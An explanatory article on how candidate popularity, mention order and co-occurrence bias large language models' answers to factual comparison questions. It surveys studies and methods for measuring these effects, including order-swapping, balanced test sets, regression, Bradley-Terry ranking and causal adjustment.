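# How popularity, mention order and similarity shift the factual answers of large language models, and how the shifts are measured

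## What a misleading cue is, and how one can be detected

Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their answers to factual questions can depend on things that have no bearing on the truth, such as which of two candidates the question names first, how famous each candidate is, or how often a candidate's name appears near the question's key words in ordinary text. A cue is any feature of the prompt or of a candidate answer that affects the model's choice. Comparison questions (which river is longer, which city has more inhabitants) are convenient for finding cues because the correct answer is on record and a researcher can draw thousands of pairs from a list.

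### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. Real models choose from many thousands of tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

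The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, mostly web pages. After each prediction, the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside its network, to make the actual next token a little more probable. Later stages use instructions paired with good responses, judgments of which of two responses is better, and problems whose solutions a program can check. Nobody enters facts into a table at any stage, and the model learns whatever it does about France in pretraining because that helps it predict text.

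A model answers a question by the same operation. After "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" the token "Charles" is a probable continuation, because the training text contains many questions followed by answers and much about Darwin. The program adds "Charles" to the text and runs the model again, which makes "Darwin" probable. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning becomes part of the text that the final answer continues.

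There remains the choice of a token from the probabilities. The simplest rule, greedy decoding, takes the likeliest token every time. The more common method is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called the temperature, τ, controls how far the draw favours the top candidates. As Jurafsky and Martin explain, the network first gives every token *w* a score *u*, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

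$$P(w) = \frac{e^{u_w/\tau}}{\sum_v e^{u_v/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the word "all" has its 0.44. At 0.5 it has 0.59, and at 0.1 it has 0.95, which is close to greedy decoding. For a question with two candidate answers, say France and Brazil, one can divide one probability by the other, and the sum cancels:

$$\frac{P(\text{France})}{P(\text{Brazil})} = e^{(u_{\text{France}} - u_{\text{Brazil}})/\tau}$$

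At a given temperature, the gap between the two scores determines the odds between the two answers. The model's knowledge of the two countries can change that gap, but so can anything else that helped it predict text during training. A small change in the gap affects how often each answer appears under sampling, but under greedy decoding it changes the answer only if it reverses which score is higher.

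### France and Brazil

The question "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" comes from *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (Chan, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study that trained small models to observe how they come to rely on misleading cues. Brazil covers 8.51 million square kilometres, about fifteen times France's area of about 552,000. But the question names France first, and France is also mentioned more often in the pretraining text of OLMo-2, a family of models with public training data. France has about 211 million mentions there and Brazil has 67 million. A model that picks the more frequently mentioned country, or the one named first, will therefore wrongly answer France.

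One wrong answer therefore does not reveal which cue produced it. A right answer is no safer, since a model that always picks the last name in the question also says Brazil. Asking again with the names reversed separates the possibilities:

| What the choice follows | Answer when France comes first | Answer when Brazil comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Land area | Brazil | Brazil |
| Number of mentions | France | France |
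| First name in the question | France | Brazil |
| Last name in the question | Brazil | France |

Real models rarely respond to only one influence. Several can affect the same gap between scores, and the strongest one on a given question determines the answer.

### When a cue is spurious, and why it may still be informative

A cue is spurious when it influences the model's choice of answer but does not determine which answer is true. Both cues in the example are spurious, because France's borders would be the same if journalists wrote half as much about it or if someone reversed the order of the options in the question.

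A spurious cue can still be informative. Across 215 countries and territories, Chan and colleagues found a correlation of 0.62 between the logarithm of a country's mentions in the OLMo-2 text and the logarithm of its area. If the two logarithms followed a joint normal distribution, the country with more mentions would be the larger one in about 71% of random pairs. A model with no geographic information could therefore score well above chance at picking the larger country by choosing the one mentioned more often.

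Researchers disagree about which features count as spurious. *Informativeness and Invariance* (2022) gives the usual intuition, that spurious correlations are useful in the training data but unreliable in general. It also examines a much stricter proposal from 2021, under which a feature is spurious if knowing it makes one answer more likely than another. That definition includes popularity, but also features that any competent reader would use.

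Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, ask instead what would happen to the correct answer if the feature changed. They define two quantities:

- The probability of necessity looks at cases where the feature is present and the answer is *y*, and is the chance that the answer would stop being *y* if the feature changed.
- The probability of sufficiency looks at cases where the feature is absent and the answer is not *y*, and is the chance that adding the feature would make it *y*.

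A director's name in a film review scores low on both necessity and sufficiency, because replacing "Spielberg" doesn't change the review's verdict. The word "not" often scores high on necessity, because removing it can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but low on sufficiency, because its presence alone doesn't determine that meaning. Joshi and colleagues count both features as spurious because neither is sufficient, but a good model should ignore the name and use "not" together with the words around it.

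Under this scheme, mention order scores zero on both counts when the question is about land area. So does popularity, since being mentioned more often doesn't change a country's area. Popularity differs from order only in that it is correlated with the answer, presumably because people have more to write about big countries. By contrast, replacing "larger" with "smaller" in the question reverses the correct answer, so a model has to use that word.

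Whether a cue is misleading also depends on the quantity being compared. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, point out that a celebrity's follower count is itself a measure of popularity, so in that case popularity is nearly the same as the answer. Mountains are a less clear case. People remember Mount Everest because it is the tallest peak, and its name probably appears near the word "tallest" very often. A model that picks Everest may have compared two heights, or it may have relied on Everest's fame or its association with that word, and the answer would be the same.

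### The same shortcut in people

People use a cue similar to popularity when they recognise only one of two objects and infer that it has the higher value. Goldstein and Gigerenzer named this the recognition heuristic in *Models of Ecological Rationality* (2002). They asked about a dozen Americans and Germans whether San Diego or San Antonio has more inhabitants. Roughly two thirds of the Americans and all of the Germans correctly chose San Diego. Every German had heard of San Diego, but about half did not recognise San Antonio. The Americans recognised both cities, so they could not use the heuristic.

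Evidence from a dozen people is anecdotal, but a larger test is consistent with it. In that test, 22 students in Chicago compared pairs of Germany's largest cities. When they recognised only one city in a pair, they chose it 90% of the time on average.

The shortcut works because large cities get more newspaper coverage, and readers learn their names from it. Goldstein and Gigerenzer counted articles in the *Chicago Tribune* that mentioned each of the 83 German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants. The counts correlated at 0.70 with population and at 0.79 with the share of Chicago residents who recognised the city. Essen and Dortmund are large but got little coverage, and recognition tended to follow the coverage. A language model learns about the world from pretraining text in much the same way, and it picks up the same kind of error.

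Whether the shortcut is reasonable depends on two numbers. The recognition validity, α, is the share of pairs with one recognised object in which that object has the higher value. In a survey of 20 Berlin residents, it averaged 0.95 for the ten largest Indian cities, 0.85 for the highest mountains and 0.69 for the longest rivers. The knowledge validity, β, is a person's accuracy when they recognise both objects. If α is larger than β, a person who recognises fewer objects can get more pairs right. With α at 0.8 and β at 0.6, someone who recognises half of 100 cities gets nearly 68% of all pairs right, compared with 60% for someone who recognises all 100.

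People seem to have some sense of when recognition is a good guide. *Cognitive Processes in Decisions Under Risk are not the Same* describes studies in which people followed recognition more often on tasks where it was more reliable. But they can also keep following it when other evidence points the other way. In another of the 2002 experiments, 21 students learned that certain well-known German cities had no major-league soccer team, which was evidence that those cities were not large. The students still chose the familiar city over an unfamiliar one in 273 of 296 cases.

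The parallel with language models is imperfect in two ways. This theory treats recognition as all or nothing, but nearly every name on such a test appears in a large model's training data, and only the frequency varies. And a model that can state both countries' areas when asked has better information than fame to use, so the defence of the shortcut in people does not apply to it. *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* also objects that nobody knows how well results on comparing city sizes carry over to novel situations, and the same doubt applies to comparison questions put to models.

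### Four kinds of test

An experimenter can reverse the order in which a prompt mentions the candidates without changing the candidates or the correct answer. Any change of answer beyond the random variation of sampling is then an effect of order. Chan and colleagues did this for comparisons of country areas, using the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model at the end of its main pretraining stage. The model chose the correct country in both orders for 78.1% of pairs and the wrong one in both orders for 9.1%. For the remaining pairs, about 13%, its choice changed with the order.

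Popularity and similarity allow no such swap, because they are properties of the candidates themselves. An experimenter can replace France with a more obscure country, but that country also has a different area and name, and those differences can affect the result. An older experiment by Joshi and colleagues gives an idea of how much this matters. They tested whether RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, wrongly inferred one sentence from another because the two shared most of their words. It was right on 56.2% of one set of such pairs and 93.6% of another, and the harder set contained grammatical constructions that were rare in its training examples.

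One remedy is to choose questions whose candidates are matched on popularity. France and Germany, for example, have almost equal mentions in the OLMo-2 text (212 million and 217 million) but clearly different areas, so popularity gives little help in deciding which is larger. Another is to use a balanced test set, which keeps the unequal pairs but makes the more popular candidate the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues. Lehmann and colleagues built one for all three cues at once, though such a set protects only against the cues its designer measured.

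**Regression.** Here the researcher keeps a broad mix of questions and fits an equation that predicts the model's choices, right or wrong. With *m* for mentions and *a* for area, a simple version is

$$\log\frac{P(\text{first})}{P(\text{second})} = b_0 + b_1\log\frac{m_1}{m_2} + b_2\log\frac{a_1}{a_2}$$

For France against Brazil the two logarithms, in base ten, are about +0.50 and −1.19, so mentions favour France and area favours Brazil. A large *b*₁ means that the choices follow fame, and a large *b*₂ means that they follow area. If every pair appears in both orders, *b*₀ measures any preference for the first or second place. Because mentions and area correlate, the data may not show how much each one influences the choices.

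**Changing the training data.** The most direct test of popularity is to train a model on text that mentions every country about equally often, and see whether the preference for famous names weakens. It did in the small models that Chan and colleagues trained, which had 163 million parameters. Repeating this at full size would cost far too much for most researchers. Even the small version does not fully isolate the effect of frequency, because evening out the counts also changes the subject matter the model learns from. Some documents must be replaced with others, perhaps leaving fewer about politics in the United States and more about tropical fruit in Madagascar.

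## Popularity of the candidates

Popularity can affect a model's factual answers in two ways. A model usually knows more about popular subjects than about obscure ones, so it answers questions about them more accurately. It can also choose a candidate because the name is popular, even when a less popular candidate is correct. Popularity is a misleading cue only in the second case, but many experiments measure the two effects together.

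### Knowledge and attraction

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears and had it complete the sentence or answer a question. They then asked about the fact without the article, in four versions, two of which reversed the question (which band played its first gig at a certain club, instead of where that band first played). A fact counted as known if most of the model's answers to each version were right.

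Google's Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most-viewed fifth of the pages and 94.5% of those from the least-viewed fifth. When it answered without reasoning first, it recalled 84.6% of the stored popular facts but only 63.3% of the stored obscure ones. Reasoning first narrowed that gap from 21 points to 12.5. The model therefore stores most of these obscure facts but retrieves them less reliably than the popular ones.

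*Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (Abdallah, Ali and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of attraction. The correct answer to one multiple-choice question was Marie de' Medici, the second wife of Henry IV of France. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, an open model from 2024, chose his first wife, Marguerite of Valois, who is more popular by Wikipedia page views. Marie's popularity score was 0.356, on a scale where the most popular option scores 1. The model gave Marguerite a probability of 0.276, barely above the 0.25 of a random guess among four options. Marguerite's popularity may have influenced the choice, though a single case cannot prove it.

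The two effects are easy to confuse in comparison questions, because the candidates are also the subjects. Frequent mentions of France may have helped a model learn how large the country is, but they may also make the model more likely to answer "France" when Brazil is correct. Knowledge depends on how much the training text contains about both countries, while attraction to the more famous candidate depends on how much more it contains about one than the other. An experiment that compares famous pairs with obscure pairs therefore mostly measures knowledge. Measuring attraction requires putting a famous candidate and an obscure one in the same question.

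### Yardsticks for popularity

Researchers cannot look up how familiar a name is to a model, so they count something that should track it.

| Yardstick | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to the entity's page over a period | Interest can rise after a model's training ends |
| Sitelinks | Wikipedia pages about the entity in different languages | Many obscure entities have the same low count |
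| Wikidata statements | Facts about the entity in Wikidata, a free database | The count depends on what volunteers chose to enter |
| DBpedia relationships | Links to other entities in DBpedia, a database drawn from Wikipedia | Some kinds of entity have more links than others |
| Mentions in the training text | Occurrences of the entity's names | Few developers publish their training text |

Studies that cover many models commonly use page views to measure popularity, because the same public number works for every model. Abdallah and colleagues checked how well page views match what models absorb. They measured the probability that each of 22 models assigned to an entity's name without a surrounding question, and found that its correlation with page views averaged 0.70. The correlation was lowest for the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters (0.51), and highest for the 32-billion-parameter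 version of the same model (0.85).

Counting mentions is more direct, but names are ambiguous. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, give the example of "us", which Wikidata lists as an alias of the United States. Counting every "us" in the training text would greatly overstate the country's popularity, so they used GPT-4.1 to discard such aliases before counting.

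### Exposure and judged popularity

Mozafari and colleagues investigated whether a model's judgments of popularity come from its training text. They used OLMo 3 because its developers publish all the training data. They indexed 27 terabytes of text, or 7.4 trillion tokens, to look up how often any name occurs.

They drew 25,000 entities from Wikidata, 5,000 each of people, locations, organisations, works of art and products. They ranked the entities within each type by exposure, the number of times an entity's name appears in the training text. They kept the top 200 and bottom 200 of each type, 2,000 entities in all. For comparison, they collected Wikipedia page views up to the end of 2024, when the training text ends. Later views would have inflated the figures for entities such as Greenland, which became more popular afterwards.

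Two models trained on this text then judged popularity, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion. The researchers questioned them in two ways:

- For the direct score, the model rated an entity's popularity from 0 to 1,000. The researchers asked three times and took the average.
- For the pairwise choice, the model saw two entities, chose the more popular one and gave a short justification. The researchers again asked three times and took the majority answer.

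The pairwise method needed about 4.8 million prompts. That total is consistent with giving both models every pair of the same type in both orders, which would cancel out any preference for the first or second name.

**From choices to a ranking.** Pairwise choices do not yet form a ranked list, and they can even be circular, with A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A. The Bradley-Terry model is a standard way to turn them into scores. It gives each entity *i* a positive strength *s* and assumes that the chance of choosing *i* over *j* is

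$$P(i \text{ over } j) = \frac{s_i}{s_i + s_j}$$

Suppose a model compares Paris, Lyon and Metz, 15 times for each pair. It chooses Paris over Lyon 10 times, Lyon over Metz 10 times, and Paris over Metz 12 times. Strengths of 4 for Paris, 2 for Lyon and 1 for Metz fit these counts exactly:

- Paris over Lyon: 4/(4+2) = 0.67, or 10 of 15
- Lyon over Metz: 2/(2+1) = 0.67, or 10 of 15
- Paris over Metz: 4/(4+1) = 0.80, or 12 of 15

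Only the ratios between the strengths matter, so 8, 4 and 2 would work equally well. Real choices rarely fit a set of strengths exactly, so the usual procedure finds the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. If each strength is written as *e* to the power of a score, the odds between two entities follow the same formula as the odds between two candidate answers at a temperature of 1. If every pair of entities is compared equally often, ranking them by strength gives the same order as ranking them by number of wins.

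**Results.** The researchers compared each ranking with the ranking by exposure, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, about 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. These are the averages over the five types:

| Ranking compared with exposure | All entities | 200 rarest per type | 200 most frequent per type |
|---|---|---|---|
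| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| Direct score, 7B model | 0.614 | 0.235 | 0.302 |
| Direct score, 32B model | 0.753 | 0.243 | 0.358 |
| Pairwise choice, 7B model | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
| Pairwise choice, 32B model | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Pairwise choices track exposure better than direct scores do, at both model sizes and in every group. The larger model's rankings also match exposure more closely than the smaller model's. For rare entities, page views are nearly useless as a guide to exposure, but the models' own judgments are still weakly related to it.

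The correlations for all entities are inflated because the sample leaves out the middle of the frequency range. A ranking that separated the 200 most frequent entities from the 200 rarest, but ordered each group at random, would score 0.75. The correlations within each group are therefore more informative, but they are modest. A correlation of 0.308 accounts for about a tenth of the variation in ranks. The averages also combine very different results for different types of entity. The 7B model's pairwise choices reached 0.541 for rare products but only 0.146 for rare people.

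Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments are closer to exposure than to Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations do not quite establish this, since all of them are with exposure. They show that the 32B model's pairwise ranking is closer to exposure than the page-view ranking is. To show that the model's ranking is closer to exposure than to page views, they would also need to compare it with page views directly. Nobody varied the exposure, so the correlations also do not show that exposure causes the judgments. Famous things appear often in text for reasons that also make them easy to recognise as famous.

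The more important limit for factual questions is that the researchers asked about popularity itself, for which exposure is good evidence, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on it. The results make it plausible that a model has a usable record of how often a name appeared in its training data, but they do not show that this record affects answers about the length of a river or the population of a city. Testing that requires questions about a quantity other than popularity, on a balanced set like the one Lehmann and colleagues built.

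### The same question about a famous and an obscure subject

The best-known early evidence on how popularity relates to models' knowledge comes from PopQA, a 2023 question set that Mallen and colleagues built around entities of very different popularity. Models' accuracy varied with the popularity of the entity in the question. PopQA also helped make page views a standard measure of popularity.

In *COMPARISONQA*, Zong, Wang and colleagues (2024) objected that such sets ask different questions about famous and obscure entities, so the questions about obscure ones might simply be harder. They instead wrote single questions that each fit two entities, one frequent and one rare. Both entities had to be of the same kind, such as two universities, so that they could easily share a question. The researchers measured frequency by the number of relationships an entity has in DBpedia. The frequent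 entities were the most connected ones that together hold a third of all relationships, and the rare ones came from the least connected ones that together hold another third.

GPT-4o-mini wrote 283,455 such questions, each with four options of similar length. It also had to avoid questions whose answer could be guessed from the entity's name, such as where the Sydney O-Class Tram mainly ran. Three postgraduate students checked 200 of the pairs and found 95.5% sound for both entities. Of the sound pairs, 9.4% still contained a hint that would help someone guess the answer.

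All 16 models did worse on the rare entity. These are three of the results, for models from 2024 that saw no worked examples first:

| Model | Frequent entity | Rare entity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.9% | 85.8% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.6% | 73.9% | 11.8 points |
| Llama 3, 8B | 65.9% | 53.8% | 12.1 points |

Zong and colleagues then looked for lucky guesses by retesting each model on the questions it had answered correctly while unsure, or wrongly while confident. The model had to judge each of the four options separately as true or false, and got credit only if all four judgments were right. In a version with worked examples, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 93.9% to 79.9% for frequent entities, and from 86.5% to 55.9% for rare ones. Some fall was inevitable, because four judgments are harder than one choice. The much larger fall for rare entities suggests that many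 of the original answers about them were based on partial knowledge.

This design removes differences in wording and provides good evidence that models have learned more about well-documented subjects. It does not fully exclude attraction, because it controls the popularity of the subjects but not of the answers. The city of a famous university may be more famous than the city of an obscure one. If so, a bias toward famous cities would raise a model's accuracy on the frequent entity and lower it on the rare one.

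A more recent experiment found that the effect of popularity on knowledge varies from model to model. Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, did not ask for particular facts. They gave a model the name of an entity and asked for everything it knew, as a list of short statements. A second model then compared the list with facts from the entity's Wikipedia article and up to 20 other web documents. Precision is the share of the model's statements that these sources support, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model's list covers. For popularity they counted Wikidata statements, and they tested 200 entities at each of three levels:

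| Model and measure | Under 20 statements | 20 to 49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, recall | 24.2% | 28.5% | 38.7% |
| GPT-5.4, precision | 75.7% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, recall | 26.4% | 27.7% | 36.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2, precision | 51.2% | 51.0% | 63.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout, recall | 7.5% | 5.9% | 8.1% |
| Llama 4 Scout, precision | 51.1% | 53.3% | 54.2% |

GPT-5.4 offered more knowledge as popularity rose, but its accuracy changed little. DeepSeek V3.2 offered more and was also more accurate, mostly at the highest popularity level. Llama 4 Scout showed no clear effect. Each figure comes from a sample of 1,000 facts or statements, so differences of up to about four points may be due to chance.

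Some of the rise in recall may come from the prompt, in which the researchers told the models to expect 50 to 100 facts or more for very popular subjects and perhaps 5 or 10 for less popular ones. A model that followed this would list more facts about popular entities even if it had learned just as much about the others. The researchers also narrowed the range of popularity by excluding every entity with fewer than ten Wikidata statements. Llama 4 Scout's recall may have stayed flat because it lists few facts about any entity. None of this contradicts the findings of Zong and colleagues, who measured whether a model can pick out a fact, while Giordano and Razniewski measured whether it lists one on its own.

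### A famous wrong answer against an obscure right one

Measuring attraction requires a different experiment, one that changes only the popularity of the wrong options and keeps the question and the right answer the same. Abdallah and colleagues built one with 12,210 questions from four existing sets. GPT-4o proposed 20 wrong answers to each question, and the researchers used page views to measure how popular each one was. They then made several versions of every question. In one, the three wrong options were drawn at random. In another, they were the three most popular, all more popular than the right answer. In a third, they were all less popular than the right answer.

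The headline results overstate the effect. When every wrong option was more popular than the right one, the correlation between being right and choosing a popular option was −0.88 on average, and 99.8% of the errors on questions whose answers the models had given unprompted went to a more popular option. But in that version every error goes to a more popular option by design. A model that ignored fame completely would also produce a strongly negative correlation. The accuracies are a fairer test:

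| Models and questions | Random wrong options | All more popular | All less popular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 open models, four sets | 42.5% | 43.8% | 43.3% |
| Llama 3 8B, one set | 44.9% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, same set | 65.1% | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, same set | 62.8% | 55.4% | 64.6% |

Famous wrong options did not lower the average accuracy of the open models, which had between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. Abdallah and colleagues point out that about 29% of the errors with famous options were on questions that the same model got right when the wrong options were obscure. These questions make up about 16% of all questions, averaged over the four sets. Since the two accuracies are almost equal, the models must have answered about another 17% correctly only when the wrong options were famous.

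This does not rule out attraction in these models. Abdallah and colleagues suggest that the most famous candidates are sometimes easy to dismiss because they have little to do with the question. That could offset any attraction due to their fame. The version with less popular options is also weaker than described, because a question kept its random candidates when GPT-4o had not proposed enough obscure ones.

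The results for the commercial models are better evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 6.4 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 7.4 when famous wrong options replaced random ones, and both did slightly better when the wrong options were obscure. OpenAI's o1-mini, an early reasoning model, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Attraction predicts these losses, but they could also arise if famous wrong answers are more plausible, since GPT-4o's plausibility ratings rose slightly with popularity (a correlation of about 0.2).

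A further version made "None of the above" the right answer and offered one very popular wrong option and two unpopular ones. The open models chose the popular option 34% of the time and the right answer 11% of the time, which leaves about 27% for each unpopular option. The models favored the popular option, but this preference was much smaller than their tendency to avoid "None of the above".

In *Popular but Wrong*, Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025) had models produce a name themselves instead of choosing from options that included a famous one. They asked who directed a film, who performed a song and where a basketball player was born, and measured popularity by sitelinks. Across five open models from 2024, the wrong answer was more popular than the right one in 44% to 79% of errors.

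If the wrong answers were no more famous than the right ones, we would expect these figures to be about 50%. The figures for films and songs ranged from 44% to 64%, which is weak evidence of attraction to more famous answers. The film directors that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrongly named were less famous than the real ones, with a median of 5 sitelinks compared with 21.

Only the basketball questions showed a strong and consistent pattern, with 69% to 79% of wrong answers naming a city more popular than the true birthplace. GPT-3.5 Turbo's wrong cities had a median of 186 sitelinks, against 75 for the true birthplaces, and it repeatedly named the same few cities. But more people are born in big cities than in small towns, so "Chicago" may be the best available guess when a model lacks a player's birthplace. A preference for famous wrong answers can therefore come from sensible guessing as well as from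 a bias toward familiar names.

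## Similarity between a candidate and the question

A candidate's similarity to the question changes from one question to another, while its popularity stays the same. Toronto is equally famous whether someone asks for the capital of Canada or of Egypt, but it is a plausible wrong answer only for Canada.

"Similarity" can mean at least three things here, and they can favour different candidates:

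| Kind of similarity | How to measure it | A wrong answer it could favour |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | Count the words that the candidate and the question have in common | Miami, as the city with the University of Miami's main campus (it is in Coral Gables) |
| Closeness of meaning | Compare word vectors | The blue whale, as the largest fish (it is the whale shark) |
| Co-occurrence | Count the passages that contain both names | Toronto, as the capital of Canada |

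A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word. A program learns the numbers from text, giving similar vectors to words with similar surroundings. "Car" and "automobile" therefore have similar vectors, even though writers usually use only one of them. Two words can be close in meaning but rarely co-occur.

### Cosine similarity

The usual way to compare two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For vectors with two numbers each, it is

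$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u_1v_1 + u_2v_2}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2}}$$

The result is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. Suppose the first number reflects how often a word appears near "snow" and the second how often it appears near "parliament". With invented values of (8, 6) for Canada, (4, 3) for Toronto, (3, 4) for Ottawa and (0, 5) for Cairo, the similarities to Canada are:

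- Toronto: (32 + 18) / (10 × 5) = 1.00
- Ottawa: (24 + 24) / (10 × 5) = 0.96
- Cairo: (0 + 30) / (10 × 5) = 0.60

Toronto gets the highest score, although Ottawa is the capital. Toronto's numbers are half as large as Canada's, but this doesn't lower its score because the cosine depends on a vector's direction, not its length. Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of numbers, and a single number rarely has such a simple meaning.

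### Answers that often appear with the subject

The capital of Canada is also the example that Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, use to explain errors from co-occurrence, though with made-up counts. Their real errors come from GPT-J, an open model from 2021 with 6 billion parameters. Its training text is public, so they could count the documents that contain both the subject and a possible answer:

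| Sentence to complete | Right answer (documents) | GPT-J's answer (documents) |
|---|---|---|
| Tim Mitchell was born in | Detroit (19) | London (246) |
| Bell Labs is owned by | Nokia (1,744) | Google (5,167) |
| Yutaka Abe died in | Kyoto (14) | Tokyo (43) |

GPT-J chose from a list of words that were right answers to some question of the same type. Kang and Choi also ranked these words by co-occurrence alone. The top-ranked word was right for about 60% of the facts, which is as good as GPT-J's result.

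When GPT-J was wrong, its answer had a higher count than the right one in 38% of cases. That share was 0% where the right answer appeared in nearly every document that mentioned the subject, and 95% where it appeared in almost none. Much of this difference is arithmetic, because the more documents contain the right answer, the fewer words can have a higher count. The frequency of the wrong answers is better evidence. On average, they appeared in 35% of the documents that mentioned the subject. Even where the right answers averaged only 1%, the wrong ones averaged 26%, probably far more than a randomly chosen city or company would.

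These figures do not separate co-occurrence from popularity. London and Google appear with many subjects because they appear often overall. Dividing each count by the word's overall frequency could correct for this, but the 38% comes from uncorrected counts.

### An early attempt to measure cause and effect

The first causal analysis of this kind is a year older. Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions*, wanted to know how answers would change if the counts in the training text were different, without the cost of retraining the models. They studied 32 models of the BERT type, an older design that fills in a blank in a sentence. For "Barack Obama was born in ___", they considered three ways in which a model could choose a word:

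- **Exact match.** The model has memorised a sentence from its training text and repeats the word that appeared there.
- **Pattern with object.** It picks the place that appears most often with "was born in", whoever the person is.
- **Subject with object.** It picks the place that appears most often with "Barack Obama", whatever the sentence is about.

The main obstacle is confounding, which happens when a third factor influences both the supposed cause and the outcome. Apple made the web browser Safari and is also the company that appears with it most often in text. A model that names Apple as the maker may have learned who made Safari or may only be repeating the most frequent pairing.

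Elazar and colleagues dealt with this in four steps, shown here for the subject-with-object hypothesis:

1. They drew a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the ones it directly influences. A standard rule then identifies which variables the analysis must hold constant. Here that is the size of the co-occurrence count, which they sorted into five ranges.
2. They compared only candidates of the right type, such as companies with other companies. Models of this kind rarely fill in a word of the wrong type, so other comparisons would reveal little.
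3. They matched each subject's most frequent companion with its second most frequent one, in the same sentence. Safari appears with Apple in 269 sentences and with Google in 256.
4. They wrote 194 "anti-patterns", which call for the same type of answer but have a different meaning. "Safari is a product of ___" should give Apple, but "Safari was sold to ___" should not. A model that gives Apple for both is responding to the name Safari and not to the rest of the sentence.

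The formula for holding the count constant is

$$P(Y \mid do(X)) = \sum_z P(Y \mid X, Z=z)\,P(Z=z)$$

Here *X* is whether a candidate is the most frequent companion, *Y* is whether the model chooses it, and *Z* is the range of the count. *do(X)* means setting *X* deliberately instead of observing it. One calculates how often the model chooses the candidate within each range, then averages these rates, weighting each range by its share of cases. Suppose 60% of cases have low counts, and the model chooses the top companion in 20% of them and the runner-up in 10%. In the other 40% of cases, it chooses them 50% and 20% of the time. The averages are 32% and 14%, so the effect is 18 percentage points.

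The real effects, in percentage points, were:

| Model | Exact match | Pattern with object | Subject with object |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 3.0 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| BERT-large | 4.1 | 9.3 | 19.8 |
| 25 retrained copies of BERT-base, average | 3.7 | 9.1 | 17.8 |
| ALBERT-xxlarge | 4.9 | 6.5 | 16.5 |
| RoBERTa-base, retrained | 5.4 | 16.6 | 5.8 |

For most of the models, the object that appears most often with the subject had the largest effect, but RoBERTa relied more on the pattern. Elazar and colleagues also ran the subject-with-object analysis on a hypothetical model that always answers correctly, and found an effect of only 0.2 points. In networks with random parameters, the effect was between −0.1 and 0.5. The effect therefore comes from training, and is not explained by correct answers that happen to appear often with their subjects.

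The effect varied widely around these averages, depending on the type of question. In the retrained copies of BERT, the subject-with-object effect was 57.6 points for capitals and 57.7 for manufacturers, but only 1.9 for places of birth. Co-occurrence with the subject therefore hardly mattered for questions like the Obama example.

The method assumes that the graph includes every important confounder, which Elazar and colleagues acknowledge can't be tested. Some of the anti-patterns are negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of ___". A model may answer "France" because the two names often appear together, or because it handles "not" badly. The models are small by today's standards and fill in blanks instead of answering questions, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

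### Co-occurrence is also how models learn facts

Every sentence that names Ottawa as the capital of Canada raises the co-occurrence count for Ottawa and Canada. A high count for the right answer therefore partly measures how often the fact appeared in the model's training data. Only a high count for a wrong answer is clearly a misleading cue. Popularity is hard to interpret for the same reason.

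For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) trained 12 models, with 170 million to 1 billion parameters, on a copy of English Wikipedia in which they had labelled the entity behind each mention. The labels distinguish Buffalo the city from Buffalo the football team and cover indirect mentions such as "the team". The researchers could therefore count, with unusual accuracy, the training passages that mention both the subject and the answer of a PopQA question, even when neither appears under its full name.

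This count tracked the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter model better than four alternatives: page views of the subject, page views of the answer, the number of passages that mention the subject alone, and the number that mention the answer alone. It also did so for models that other developers trained on broader data. LMEnt models answered 7.4% of all PopQA questions correctly, but 66% of those whose subject and answer often appear together. Popularity may therefore predict accuracy partly because famous subjects appear with their answers more often. The evidence is correlational, since Gottesman and colleagues did not add or remove passages to see whether accuracy changed.

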